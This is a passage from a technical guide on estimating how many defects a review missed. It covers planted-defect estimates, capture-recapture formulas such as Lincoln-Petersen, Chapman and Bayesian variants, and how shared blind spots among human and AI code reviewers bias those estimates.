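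One way to get such faults is to give a model ordinary work and keep its mistakes. *BugPilot* (2025) had an AI agent add features to programs and collected the cases where the agent accidentally broke something else. A few types of bug dominated earlier synthetic collections, but these bugs were spread more evenly across types. They were also harder to repair. A strong coding agent fixed 41.4% of them, compared with 63.5% of the bugs in another collection.

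If a language model also wrote the work under review, the mistakes it makes naturally should match the real defects more closely than bugs it inserts on request. However, someone still has to choose which mistakes to plant. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) collected 73,785 faulty programs written by language models and scored each fault from 0, for the easiest to detect, to nearly 1. The median was 0.66, which counts as easy in the study. It then dropped every fault below 0.75 and kept only the hardest one for each task and model, leaving 6,066. This selection makes sense for a study of demanding test methods, but a team that planted those faults would probably find a smaller share of them than of its real defects. It would then overestimate the number of defects in its own work, much as it would with the Siemens faults.

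### Estimating each class separately

The main way to deal with unequal difficulty is to divide the defects into classes and estimate each class separately. Suppose a team plants 25 logic errors and 15 omissions in a large document. The reviewers find 22 of the planted logic errors and 6 of the planted omissions, along with 88 real logic errors and 12 real omissions.

| Class | Planted | Planted defects found | Real defects found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
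|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic errors | 25 | 22 (88%) | 88 | 100 | 12 |
| Omissions | 15 | 6 (40%) | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Sum of the two classes | 40 | 28 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Both classes pooled | 40 | 28 (70%) | 100 | 143 | 43 |

The pooled estimate is higher because the planted defects include too many omissions. They make up 38% of the planted defects but, according to the separate estimates, only 23% of the real ones. Since reviewers find omissions less often, the extra ones lower the pooled detection rate to 70%, when the reviewers found about 77% of the real defects.

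A different mix of planted defects could have made the pooled estimate too low. With 35 planted logic errors and 5 planted omissions, found at the same rates as before, the pooled detection rate would be 82%, and the team would estimate that about 22 defects remained. Separate estimates avoid this problem because the team doesn't have to guess what proportion of the real defects belongs to each class. It only needs planted defects that are as hard to find as real ones of the same class.

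Most of the real defects that the reviewers found were logic errors, but most of those they missed were omissions. So a second review that looks for what is missing from the document would probably be more useful than another general one.

Dividing the defects into classes leaves a smaller sample in each. With 6 of 15 planted omissions found, the Wilson interval from the previous section puts the detection rate between 20% and 64%, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from 7 to 49 real omissions. Narrower classes would make the planted and real defects more alike, but the team would need many more planted defects to get a usable estimate for each class.

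Separate estimates also don't help if the planted defects in a class are easier to find than the real ones. Deleting a paragraph to plant an omission may leave a gap in the numbering or a reference to a missing section, while a requirement the author never considered leaves neither. If reviewers find 40% of the planted omissions but only 20% of the real ones, and they find 12 real omissions, the estimate will be 30 when there are actually 60.

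The estimate leaves out any class of defect that nobody thought to plant. Suppose the same document also contains 20 passages based on misread requirements and the reviewers notice none of them. The table does not change, and the team still expects 30 remaining defects when 50 remain. If the reviewers notice 2 of the 20, the team learns that the class exists, but it has no detection rate for it. If it applied the pooled rate of 70%, it would estimate about 3 misread requirements in total. The team could plant defects of this class in the next document, but for this one it can only report that it has no estimate for the class.

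## Estimating from the overlap between two reviewers

When two people review the same work separately, comparing their lists gives an estimate based on real defects, so nobody has to invent any. The estimate still omits any class of defect that both reviewers overlook.

### From animals to defects

Biologists had used the method for decades before anyone applied it to documents. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark in 1896, and to Lincoln, who independently worked out the same method for waterfowl in 1930. In *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976), the mathematician George Polya used it to estimate how many misprints remain after two proofreaders have read the same proofs. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, a reader then pointed out that Chandra Sekar and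 Deming had already published the same formula for estimating births and deaths.

El-Emam and Laitenberger compare defects to animals and each reviewer to a day of trapping. Small mammals stay in their nests when it rains, so fewer are trapped on rainy days, just as some reviewers find fewer defects than others. Older animals move less and are harder to trap on any day, like defects that are hard for every reviewer to find.

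Some features of trapping have no counterpart in review. An animal that has found food in a trap may come back for more. Biologists have models for this, but they depend on the order of the trapping days, and two reviewers who work separately have no such order. Defects also don't carry tags as captured animals do, so someone has to decide whether an entry on one list describes the same defect as an entry on the other.

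### Filling in the missing cell

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 defects in a document and reviewer B finds 24, and 18 defects are on both lists. (The numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Missed by A | 6 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 24 | unknown | N |

The two reviewers found 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 different defects. The number that both missed is the unknown cell in the second row.

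B found 18 of A's 30 defects, or 60%. If B's chance of finding a defect is the same whether or not A found it, B should also have found about 60% of the defects that A missed. B found 6 of those, so A missed about 10, and B missed about 4 of those 10. The estimated total is 30 + 10 = 40 defects.

In general, let A find a defects and B find b, with m in common. The number that both missed is then about

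(a − m) × (b − m) / m,

and adding the a + b − m defects already found gives

N = a × b / m.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. In the example, 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Polya derived the formula differently. If A finds each defect with probability p and B with probability q, independently, the expected counts are Np for A, Nq for B and Npq for both. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves N. Polya then assumed that the actual counts were close to the expected ones. The formula doesn't require the two reviewers to be equally good, and it also estimates how good each one is. A found 18 of B's 24 defects, or 75%, and B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. At those rates, they should together find 90% of all defects, which agrees with the 36 they found out of an estimated 40.

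### Chapman's correction and the standard error

Small changes in the overlap have a large effect. With the same 30 and 24 defects but 17 in common, the estimated number missed would be 5.4, and with 19 in common it would be 2.9. As with planted defects, the simple formula tends to be too high on average when the numbers are small. In 1951 the statistician Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

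For the example, this gives 31 × 25 / 19 − 1 = 39.8, so the estimated number of missed defects falls from 4 to 3.8. The corrected formula for planted defects applies the same correction, with the planted defects in place of A's list. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version for two reviewers, based on simulations described in a later section.

The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

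(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)].

In the example, the variance is 31 × 25 × 12 × 6 / (19² × 20), or about 7.7. The standard error is the square root, about 2.8 defects. The team wants to know how many defects the review missed, and 2.8 is nearly three quarters of that estimate, 3.8, though it is small relative to the estimated total of 40.

The usual range, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is 34 to 45 defects. Its lower end is impossible because the reviewers have already found 36. Trying each total in turn with the urn model, as for planted defects, gives a better range of 36 to 51. Even if all the assumptions hold, the reviewers may therefore have missed anywhere from 0 to 15 defects.

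### A higher estimate from Bayes' theorem

Webster and Kemp, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, became interested in the method as a way to check literature searches in which two people look for relevant papers in the same collection. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each possible total, given the two counts and the overlap, and concluded that the usual estimates are often too small.

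Their calculation needs starting assumptions. Each searcher's detection rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with no value more likely than another, and all totals are about equally likely before the search. The average number missed is then

(a − m + 1) × (b − m + 1) / m.

For the two reviewers this gives 13 × 7 / 18 = 5.1 missed defects, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Chapman's estimate is 3.8, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The averages differ because the probabilities have a long tail on the high side. The most likely number missed is 3, but there is about an 11% chance that 10 or more remain.

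This formula applies when both reviewers try to find every error. If each had stopped after finding a preset number of errors, as biologists may do when catching animals, the denominator would be m − 2 and the average would be 5.7.

Calling Chapman's estimate "too small" needs some qualification, because it is about right on average over many reviews of the same document. Webster and Kemp instead average over the totals that could have produced one particular result, so their answer depends on what they assume about totals beforehand. They also try an assumption that makes large totals progressively less likely, which gives 4.6 missed defects in the example. A team with good records of similar documents could choose a better assumption than either of these.

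When the overlap is large, the choice of formula hardly matters. In one medical literature review, one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 in common. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 3.3 papers missed by both, and Webster and Kemp's gives 3.9.

The choice of formula matters much more when one reviewer finds very little. Suppose A finds 20 defects and B finds only 2, both also found by A. The simple formula and Chapman's both estimate a total of 20, with nothing missed, and the variance formula gives a standard error of zero. But even if A finds only half of all defects, A would still find both of B's one time in four. Webster and Kemp's formula estimates 9.5 missed defects with a standard deviation of 17, which much better reflects the uncertainty left by only two matches.

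### When the overlap is small or zero

The next table shows what happens when A finds 10 defects, B finds 8, and the lists have little in common.

| In both lists | Different defects found | Missed, simple formula | Missed, Chapman | Missed, Webster and Kemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 17 | 63 | 32 | 80 |
| 0 | 18 | undefined | 80 | undefined |

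With three matches, the formulas already disagree by a factor of nearly two, and losing one match can at least double any of the estimates. Webster and Kemp found published cases of this kind in epidemiology, where researchers compare lists of people. One pair of lists had 21 and 19 names, with one in common. The simple formula gives a total of 399, Chapman's gives 219, and Webster and Kemp's gives 438. Webster and Kemp's standard deviation is undefined when there is only one match.

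When there are no matches, the simple formula divides by zero, as another of Polya's readers pointed out. Chapman's formula still gives a number, which is part of its appeal. With m = 0, the estimated number missed is a × b, or 80 in the table, but nothing in the data supports 80 rather than 300. The result can support a lower limit on the total but no upper limit, as is also the case when reviewers find none of the planted defects.

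An even less informative case appears in a preprint from April 2026. Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, describes a procedure for working with AI tools in stages, in which one tool builds a document and a different tool audits it. The preprint uses its own production as an example. Claude wrote a draft, and ChatGPT's audit found 12 problems, including a claim attributed to someone who had not made it and a count that did not add up. Calboreanu counts Claude as a reviewer who had found none of the 12, notes that the simple formula is undefined, and applies Chapman's:

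(0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12.

This 12 is the auditor's own count. If one reviewer finds nothing, the overlap must be zero, and Chapman's formula becomes (b + 1) − 1, which is b, the other reviewer's count. The estimated total would therefore equal the auditor's count whether the auditor had found 3 problems or 500, and the estimated number missed would be zero in either case.

The variance formula also gives zero here, because one of its factors is a − m. Calboreanu does say that the confidence interval is extremely wide, but in fact it has no upper limit. A reviewer who finds nothing will have no matches with the other whether the draft contains 12 problems or 12,000, so the absence of matches is not evidence for one total over another.

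Claude was also not a second reviewer, because it wrote the draft. An author who notices an error while writing normally corrects it, so the error is no longer there for an auditor to find. An author's corrections and an auditor's findings will therefore have almost no overlap, however good both are at finding errors. To use the formula, Calboreanu would have needed a second tool to audit the finished draft without seeing the first audit.

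The preprint nevertheless lists the estimate among its findings. It compares the 12 with the 7 it says the first pass found, and calls this strong evidence that a single audit is not enough. If the first pass did find only 7 of the 12, the counts alone show that later passes found more, and the estimate adds nothing. Later audits of revised versions found further problems, such as inconsistencies in the priority scheme and overstated claims of novelty. The revisions may have introduced some of these problems, but the problems are still a reason to doubt that the first draft had exactly 12.

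Calboreanu presents the formula as a way to interpret the results rather than as proof of them, and acknowledges that the data are limited. All 200 interactions in the study come from one person, who also judged the outcomes, and there was no controlled experiment. But a larger study would not have fixed this estimate, because the formula was applied to only one reviewer's findings.

### What the formula assumes

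The estimate of 40 in the main example depends on four assumptions:

1. Both reviewers examine the same fixed set of defects.
2. They work independently, so that one reviewer's finding a defect does not change the chance that the other finds it.
3. For each reviewer, all the defects are equally easy to find.
4. The team knows which reports are real defects and which reports on the two lists describe the same one.

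The first is mostly a matter of organization. If the author corrects A's 30 defects before B starts reading, B cannot find any of them and the overlap is zero. Splitting up the work causes a similar problem. Suppose a document has 60 defects, 20 in each third. A reads the first two thirds and B the last two, and each finds half of the defects in the pages they read. Each finds 20, but both read only the middle third, so only about 5 defects are on both lists. The estimate is 20 × 20 / 5 = 80, a third too high.

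The second and third assumptions are harder to satisfy. Polya calls independence essential. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers miss them and then overestimate how complete their search was. The next section deals with both problems.

The standard error does not account for any of this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports two AI reviews of material with 150 known errors. An automatic matcher credited one review with finding 56 of the errors and the other with 64, including 35 that both found. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 102 errors with a standard error of about 7, so the usual 95% range runs from 88 to 115, far below the true 150. The estimate implies that the two reviews together missed 17 errors, but they missed 65.

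### Which reports are real and which are the same

The fourth assumption usually holds in proofreading. A misprint has an exact place on the page, so it is usually obvious whether a report is correct and whether two people have marked the same misprint. Review comments on a design or a program are harder to match. One reviewer may describe the cause of a failure and the other its effect, fifty lines further on. One may write that error handling is missing throughout, while the other lists three places where it is missing. Someone has to decide how to count these cases before using the formula.

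The table shows how mistakes at this stage affect the example with 30 and 24 defects. The number missed is the estimated total minus the number of distinct defects the team believes it has found.

| Mistake | A's count | B's count | Matches | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 4 |
| Six different false alarms from each reviewer | 36 | 30 | 18 | 60 | 12 |
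| The same six false alarms from both | 36 | 30 | 24 | 45 | 3 |
| Four matches not recognized | 30 | 24 | 14 | 51 | 11 |
| Four pairs of different defects wrongly matched | 30 | 24 | 22 | 33 | 1 |
| Six different false alarms each and four matches not recognized | 36 | 30 | 14 | 77 | 25 |

Twelve false alarms raise the estimated total by 20 because they increase both reviewers' counts, which the formula multiplies together. The team has to remove false alarms before it calculates the estimate. If it calculates a total of 60 first and then removes the 12 false alarms, it will have 36 real defects and conclude that 24 remain, six times the correct estimate of 4.

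False alarms that both reviewers raise add to the estimated total, but they also add matches, which make the reviewers look more thorough, so the estimated number missed falls from 4 to 3. Wrong matches are more dangerous for a team deciding whether to stop. In the example, they give an estimated total of 33, although the reviewers have already found 36 different defects. The team cannot see the contradiction because it has counted only 32.

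### Reviews by AI models

AI reviewers make both problems harder because they write many comments, a large share of which may be wrong or trivial. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured this on real code in *CR-Bench*. They took bugs that had been reported and fixed in large open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that introduced it. An AI reviewer then examined that pull request without knowing about the bug. The results cover 174 manually checked cases.

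Pereira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. Each model reviewed the code both in a single pass and with instructions to go back and look for bugs it had missed. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, those that made some other valid suggestion, and noise, meaning comments that were false, irrelevant or insignificant.

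| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments that identified the known bug | Comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27% | 3.6% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18% | 3.5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2, asked to look again | 33% | 5.1% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to look again | 28% | 3.2% | 52% |

These percentages imply between five and nine comments per pull request. Asking the models to look again helped them find more of the known bugs but doubled the share of noise for both.

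Suppose two AI reviewers produce noise at one of these rates and never raise the same false alarm. As in the example, they find 30 and 24 real errors, with 18 in common. If nobody removes the noise, a rate of 16% raises the estimate from 40 to 57, and a rate of 52% raises it to about 176.

The noise figures probably underestimate false alarms in the sense used here, because the valid suggestions include style improvements, which are not defects. They also include unhandled special cases, which may well be defects. So the share of comments that are not real defects lies between the noise rate and the 95% or more that did not identify the known bug. A team needs its own rule for what counts as a defect and has to apply it the same way to both lists.

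Accepting only the bugs on an existing list can't solve the problem. Pereira and colleagues say that their list may not cover every problem in a pull request, and *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a later version, repeats the warning. *Active-SWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents look for bugs without a bug report to guide them, shows how much a recorded list can leave out. Human experts compared the valid bugs that three agents had found with the recorded ones. Only 48% of one agent's valid bugs matched a recorded bug, as did 16% and 10% of the other two agents'. Treating every unlisted report as a false alarm would have discarded most of the real defects these agents found.

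Someone therefore has to judge the reports one by one, and because there are so many, the judge is often another model. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Active-SWE*, two models and a group of human experts judged the agents' reports and gave nearly the same overall scores (69, 70 and 68). That is encouraging, but judges can agree on the overall score while disagreeing about individual reports, which determine the overlap. Mahmud, whose AI reviewers often rejected correct circuit designs, advises teams to measure how often their reviewers do this and to check a reviewer's explanation before accepting it. The explanations also matter for matching, because two reviewers who reject the same module for different reasons have not found the same defect.

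Matching is more work than checking, because each report on one list could match any report on the other. Two lists of 30 reports each make 900 possible pairs. Calboreanu mentions a separate audit in which 52 raw findings came down to 19 distinct ones, although the counts given for the four rounds add up to 21. A difference of two matches would move the estimate in the main example by about five defects.

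*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of matcher matters. It measures how much the criticisms in different reviews of a scientific paper overlap, using a language model to extract the claims and group those with the same meaning. The measured overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, depending on which model grouped the claims. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is inversely proportional to the number of matches. If that number varied in the same proportion while the reviewers' counts stayed fixed, two teams using different models could estimate 40 and 54 defects from the same two reviews.

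A team can at least check how much its estimate depends on such choices. A person can decide the clear cases and mark the doubtful pairs, and the team can then calculate the total twice, first counting all the doubtful pairs as matches and then counting none of them. In the example, if 14 matches are certain and 4 are doubtful, the estimated number missed is between 4 and 11, before allowing for chance.

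## When reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers who work independently can still miss the same defects, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. The team estimates reviewer A's detection rate from the share of reviewer B's defects that A also found. If B found mostly easy defects, that share overstates A's detection rate, and the team underestimates how many defects both reviewers missed.

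### How shared difficulty lowers the estimate

For any one defect, let p be the chance that A finds it and q the chance that B does. Both may vary from defect to defect. Since the reviewers work separately, the chance that both find it is p × q. If p̄ and q̄ are the averages over all N defects, A should find about N × p̄ defects and B about N × q̄. The overlap should be about N times the average of p × q, which is

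p̄q̄ + C,

where C is the covariance of p and q. It is positive if the defects that are easier than average for A tend to be easier for B too. Putting these quantities into a × b / m shows that, in a large document, the estimate approaches

N × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + C).

This equals N only if C is zero. C is zero if one reviewer is equally likely to find every defect, even if the other finds some defects more easily than others. If C is positive, the estimate is too low.

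Suppose a document has 60 easy defects, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 40 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. (This and the other worked examples are invented unless a source is named.) On average, the review goes like this:

| | Defects | A finds | B finds | Both find | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 54 | 54 | 48.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 32.4 |
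| Total | 100 | 58 | 58 | 49 | 33 |

The estimated total is 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69. The reviewers have found 67 different defects, so the team concludes that 2 remain when 33 actually do. With p̄q̄ = 0.336 and C = 0.154, the formula gives the same estimate, 100 × 0.336 / 0.490.

A found 58% of all the defects but 84% of those on B's list, because that list contains 54 easy defects and only 4 hard ones. A team that planted 54 easy defects and 4 hard ones in this document would overestimate A's detection rate in the same way.

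Chapman's formula gives a standard error of only 1.5 defects, and so a 95% range of about 66 to 72. In a document ten times as long with the same mix of defects, the range would be narrower relative to the total, but it would still centre on 69% of the true total.

If each reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each hard defect, instead of 10%, the estimated total would be 93, only 7% too low. But the team would expect 4 missed defects when there were about 11.

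### Reviewers with different strengths

The estimate is too high instead of too low when the defects that are easy for one reviewer are hard for the other. Suppose a document has 50 logic errors and 50 omissions. Reviewer A finds 80% of the logic errors and 20% of the omissions, and reviewer B does the reverse. Each finds 50 defects, but they have only 16 in common, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 16, or about 156. Together they have found 84 of the 100 defects, so 16 remain, but the team believes that 72 do.

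Estimating each class separately solves this problem, as it did for planted defects. For the logic errors, A finds 40 and B finds 10, with 8 in common, which gives the correct total of 50. The same calculation works for omissions. It would also work for the easy and hard defects in the first example if the team could tell them apart. But although a reader can recognize an omission, they can't tell from a defect how many other people would have overlooked it. Even if the team could separate out the hard defects, the two reviewers would have an average of only 0.4 of a defect in common, so most reviews would have no matches and no usable estimate.

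Real reviewers probably share some blind spots and also have different strengths, and the errors these cause in the estimate can partly cancel. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances of capture may bias an estimate in arbitrary ways.

Conversation between reviewers also increases the overlap. In the previous section's example, A found 30 defects and B found 24, with 18 in common. If A had told B about four defects that B would otherwise have missed, B's list would have grown to 28 and the overlap to 22. The estimated number missed would have fallen from 4 to about 2. A team can prevent this by keeping the reviewers apart, but some defects will still be harder than others for both reviewers to find.

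The team also can't detect the problem from the two lists, because the lists give only three numbers (the two counts and the overlap) and there are now four unknowns: N, the two average detection rates and C.

### Why more reviewers do not settle the total

With more reviewers, a team can count the defects that exactly one person found, that exactly two found, and so on. These counts often show that some defects are harder to find than others, but the team can't tell from them how many very hard defects everyone missed.

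Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of unequal difficulty can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. One of his later examples translates easily into a review. Four reviewers find 65 different defects. Exactly one reviewer found 28 of them, exactly two found 18, exactly three found 12, and all four found 7. At least two patterns of difficulty predict these counts:

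- Each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding any of three quarters of the defects and a 75% chance of finding any of the rest. The four reviewers together then find 76% of the defects, so the total is about 85 and they missed 20.
- The chances follow a smooth curve, a beta distribution, with an average of 25%. For more than a quarter of the defects the chance is below 5%. The four reviewers then find 51%, so the total is 128 and they missed 63.

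The expected length of one reviewer's list is N times the average chance of finding a defect. The expected overlap of two lists is N times the average of the squared chance, and for three and four lists it is N times the average of the third and fourth powers. In the second pattern, N is one and a half times as large as in the first, but each of these four averages is two thirds as large, so both patterns give the same expected counts.

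Under both patterns, each reviewer finds 32 defects and each pair shares 16. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total from any two lists is therefore 64, one fewer than the four reviewers together have already found.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the data do determine the total if the analyst knows which family of patterns to consider. If there are at most two levels of difficulty, four reviewers are enough in principle, and three levels require six. If the chances follow a beta distribution, three reviewers are enough. Link accepted the proof but was not reassured. The example above comes from his response to Holzmann and colleagues, and each of its two patterns belongs to a family for which they had shown that four reviewers are enough. The analyst can't tell from the counts which family is right, and Link says that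 analysts usually choose one for convenience.

Even if no defect is nearly impossible to find, the data may not determine how many were missed. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives an example with six rounds of trapping, in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point. Two patterns of capture probabilities predict identical data, but for every 100 animals seen, one implies 15 unseen and the other 22. In a second example, with five rounds, the two patterns imply 83 and 156 unseen, but their predictions differ so slightly that only an extremely large sample could separate them.

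Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that an analysis can overcome the problem by keeping the unknown total in the calculation instead of considering only the animals seen. That may help in some cases, but totals of 85 and 128 predict the same average counts in the example above, so one review with four reviewers would give little reason to prefer either total. The estimators in the next section allow for unequal difficulty, but all of them have to assume something about the defects that nobody found.

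### Defects that leave no trace

The extreme case is a defect that no reviewer can find. Adding twenty of these to a document changes neither reviewer's list, so the overlap and the estimate stay the same. Link notes that an analyst can then estimate only the observable part of the population.

Such defects occur in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe a proposed change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. The code contained a faulty condition, but a comment beside it and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. All the AI models they compared accepted the condition as correct, so comparing any number of those reviews would give no sign of the bug.

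*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes estimating only the number of members whose chance of capture is above some threshold, rather than the whole population. In a review, this could be the number of defects that a reviewer has at least a 10% chance of finding. In the paper's simulations, this number was much easier to estimate reliably than the total. But it leaves out the defects below the threshold, which still matter to a team that wants to know how many errors will reach its users.

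### Independently written programs that fail together

Software engineers met the same problem with multiversion programming, a method for making software more reliable. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a system runs all of them and takes a vote. This works well if the programs fail on different inputs. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the other, both should fail on only one input in a million.

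John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases, and as many as eight failed on the same one. Although the programmers had worked separately, these shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs failed independently.

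Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a reason in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are more likely than others to make a randomly chosen program fail. The chance that two independently written programs both fail on the same randomly chosen input is the square of the average failure chance plus the variance of that chance across inputs. Unless all inputs are equally difficult, joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent.

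A reviewer missing a defect corresponds to a program failing on an input, and the arithmetic is the same. In the example with 60 easy and 40 hard defects, each reviewer misses 42%. If the misses were independent, both reviewers would miss 42% of 42%, or about 18 of the 100 defects. The covariance between their misses adds about 15, for a total of 33.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to programs written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if one method does well on inputs where the other does badly. Two such programs would fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Similarly, reviewers with opposite strengths find more defects between them, but their small overlap makes the estimate of remaining defects too high.

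### Whether AI reviewers miss the same defects

A team that runs an AI reviewer twice gets two lists of errors, with no communication between the runs. But both runs use the same model, so we might expect them to miss many of the same errors. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to check this, and to check whether using different models helps.

Researchers took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents then searched the old versions for bugs without seeing the later fixes. The agents ran on ten models, one of which, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, searched every project ten times.

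To compare models, Paina and colleagues grouped the maintainers' bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found them. Other models found only 5% of the bugs that no Luna run had found, but 87% of those that all nine had found. If the other models had found bugs at random within each type, they would have found between 12% and 17% of every group. A bug that is easy for one model to find is therefore usually easy for others too, and this positive covariance makes estimates too low.

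The repeated runs allow a more direct test. After duplicates were removed, an average Luna run reported about 2,640 findings, and another run repeated 57% of them. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total from two such runs is 2,640 / 0.57, or about 4,600, but the ten runs together produced 7,472 different findings. Similarly, the estimate from two runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is about 12,300, but its five runs together produced 15,233 different findings.

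These totals include false alarms. A panel of AI judges rejected about a tenth of a sample of Luna's findings and more than a quarter of Muse Spark's, and findings that turn up only once may be wrong more often. The comparison therefore tests how well the formula predicts further findings, including false alarms. The formula still predicts them badly, even though the runs could not influence one another.

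Adding runs helps only if the model used to analyse them allows for some findings being less likely to turn up than others. A model that gives every finding the same chance estimates a total of 7,577 for Luna, only about a hundred more than the ten runs had found, even though the last five runs had added almost 1,800. The model that fitted best assumes an endless supply of increasingly rare findings. A project has a finite number of bugs, so if new findings did keep coming, nearly all of them would eventually be false alarms.

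Mixing models may not help much either. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three separate code reviews into one. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, caught 57% of the known bugs in its first five comments. Combining three reviews by the same model raised this to 61%, and using three different models gave 60%. If reviewers missed bugs independently, three who each caught 57% would find about 92% between them. Shared misses may not explain the whole gap, because the agent that combined the reviews could drop correct comments.

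Paina and colleagues also estimated how many bugs the projects had contained, using only the maintainers' fixes. Like the removal design for software testing, their method relies on how quickly discoveries slow down. They fitted three curves to the timing of the fixes, which gave these totals, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Curve | Bugs fixed within 5 years | Within 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
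| Exponential | 5,200 | 7,200 | 13,000 |
| Weibull | 5,300 | 7,500 | 15,100 |
| Lognormal | 5,900 | 9,400 | 747,900 |

When Paina and colleagues fitted the curves to the first half of the fixes and predicted the second half, the predictions were between 4% and 12% too low. The lognormal curve did best, and it also gives the enormous eventual total. The three curves give fairly similar predictions for the next five years, but their estimates for the bugs that would take longest to appear differ by a factor of more than 50. The same difficulty arises with Link's animals, since the answer depends on what people didn't find, which the data don't describe. Paina and colleagues conclude that the fixes give a lower limit on the number of bugs but no upper limit.

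### A person and an agent as the two reviewers

If AI models share blind spots, a person might make a better second reviewer. Yang and colleagues assembled a benchmark that shows to what extent people and AI agents miss the same bugs. It contains 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, and each change has one known bug. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the project accepted (merged) the change. In the other half, the bug got through and somebody reported it later. The agents reviewed each change without knowing that it contained a bug.

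In its first five comments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The two rates would be equal if the overlap method's assumptions held. All ten models in the comparison did worse on the bugs that people had missed.

The size of the resulting error depends on the share of bugs that people catch before merging. Suppose there are 100 bugs and people catch 50. Opus 5 finds 39.8 of those and 32.1 of the other 50, or 71.9 in all. The estimated total is 50 × 71.9 / 39.8, or about 90, which is 10% too low. The table shows the same calculation for three other models.

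| Model | Rate on bugs people caught | Rate on bugs people missed | Estimated total (true total 100) | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 90 | 8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 87 | 13 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 81 | 13 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 77 | 15 | 39 |

In each case, the estimated number missed is half the actual number or less.

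The assumption that the two groups are equal is convenient, but it may not hold for ordinary projects. Yang and colleagues report finding similar numbers of both kinds of bug (49.7% and 50.3%), but they sampled and filtered each kind separately. If people caught only a quarter of the bugs before merging, the estimate with Opus 5 would be about 15% too low.

The two groups may also differ in ways other than difficulty. A reviewer's comment tends to concern something visible in the change, while a later bug report often describes a failure in use. Agents were much better at finding bugs that were visible in the change than bugs that required knowing the rest of the project or running the program. This difference may explain part of the gap, and it would affect people too.

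A more serious limitation is that the benchmark includes only bugs that a person eventually found. The true error would be larger if there are bugs that nobody has found, and smaller if there are bugs that only agents find. For example, if Opus 5 had found another 40 bugs that no person ever reported, its rate on the bugs people missed would be 72.1 out of 90, or 80%, and the error would vanish. The 10% is therefore a useful illustration of shared difficulty, but it should not be used as a correction factor.

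Agents probably find many real bugs beyond the ones maintainers fixed. In PROBE, no model found more than 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and at most about 8% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs. But a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings as real. One of the researchers independently graded some of the findings and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

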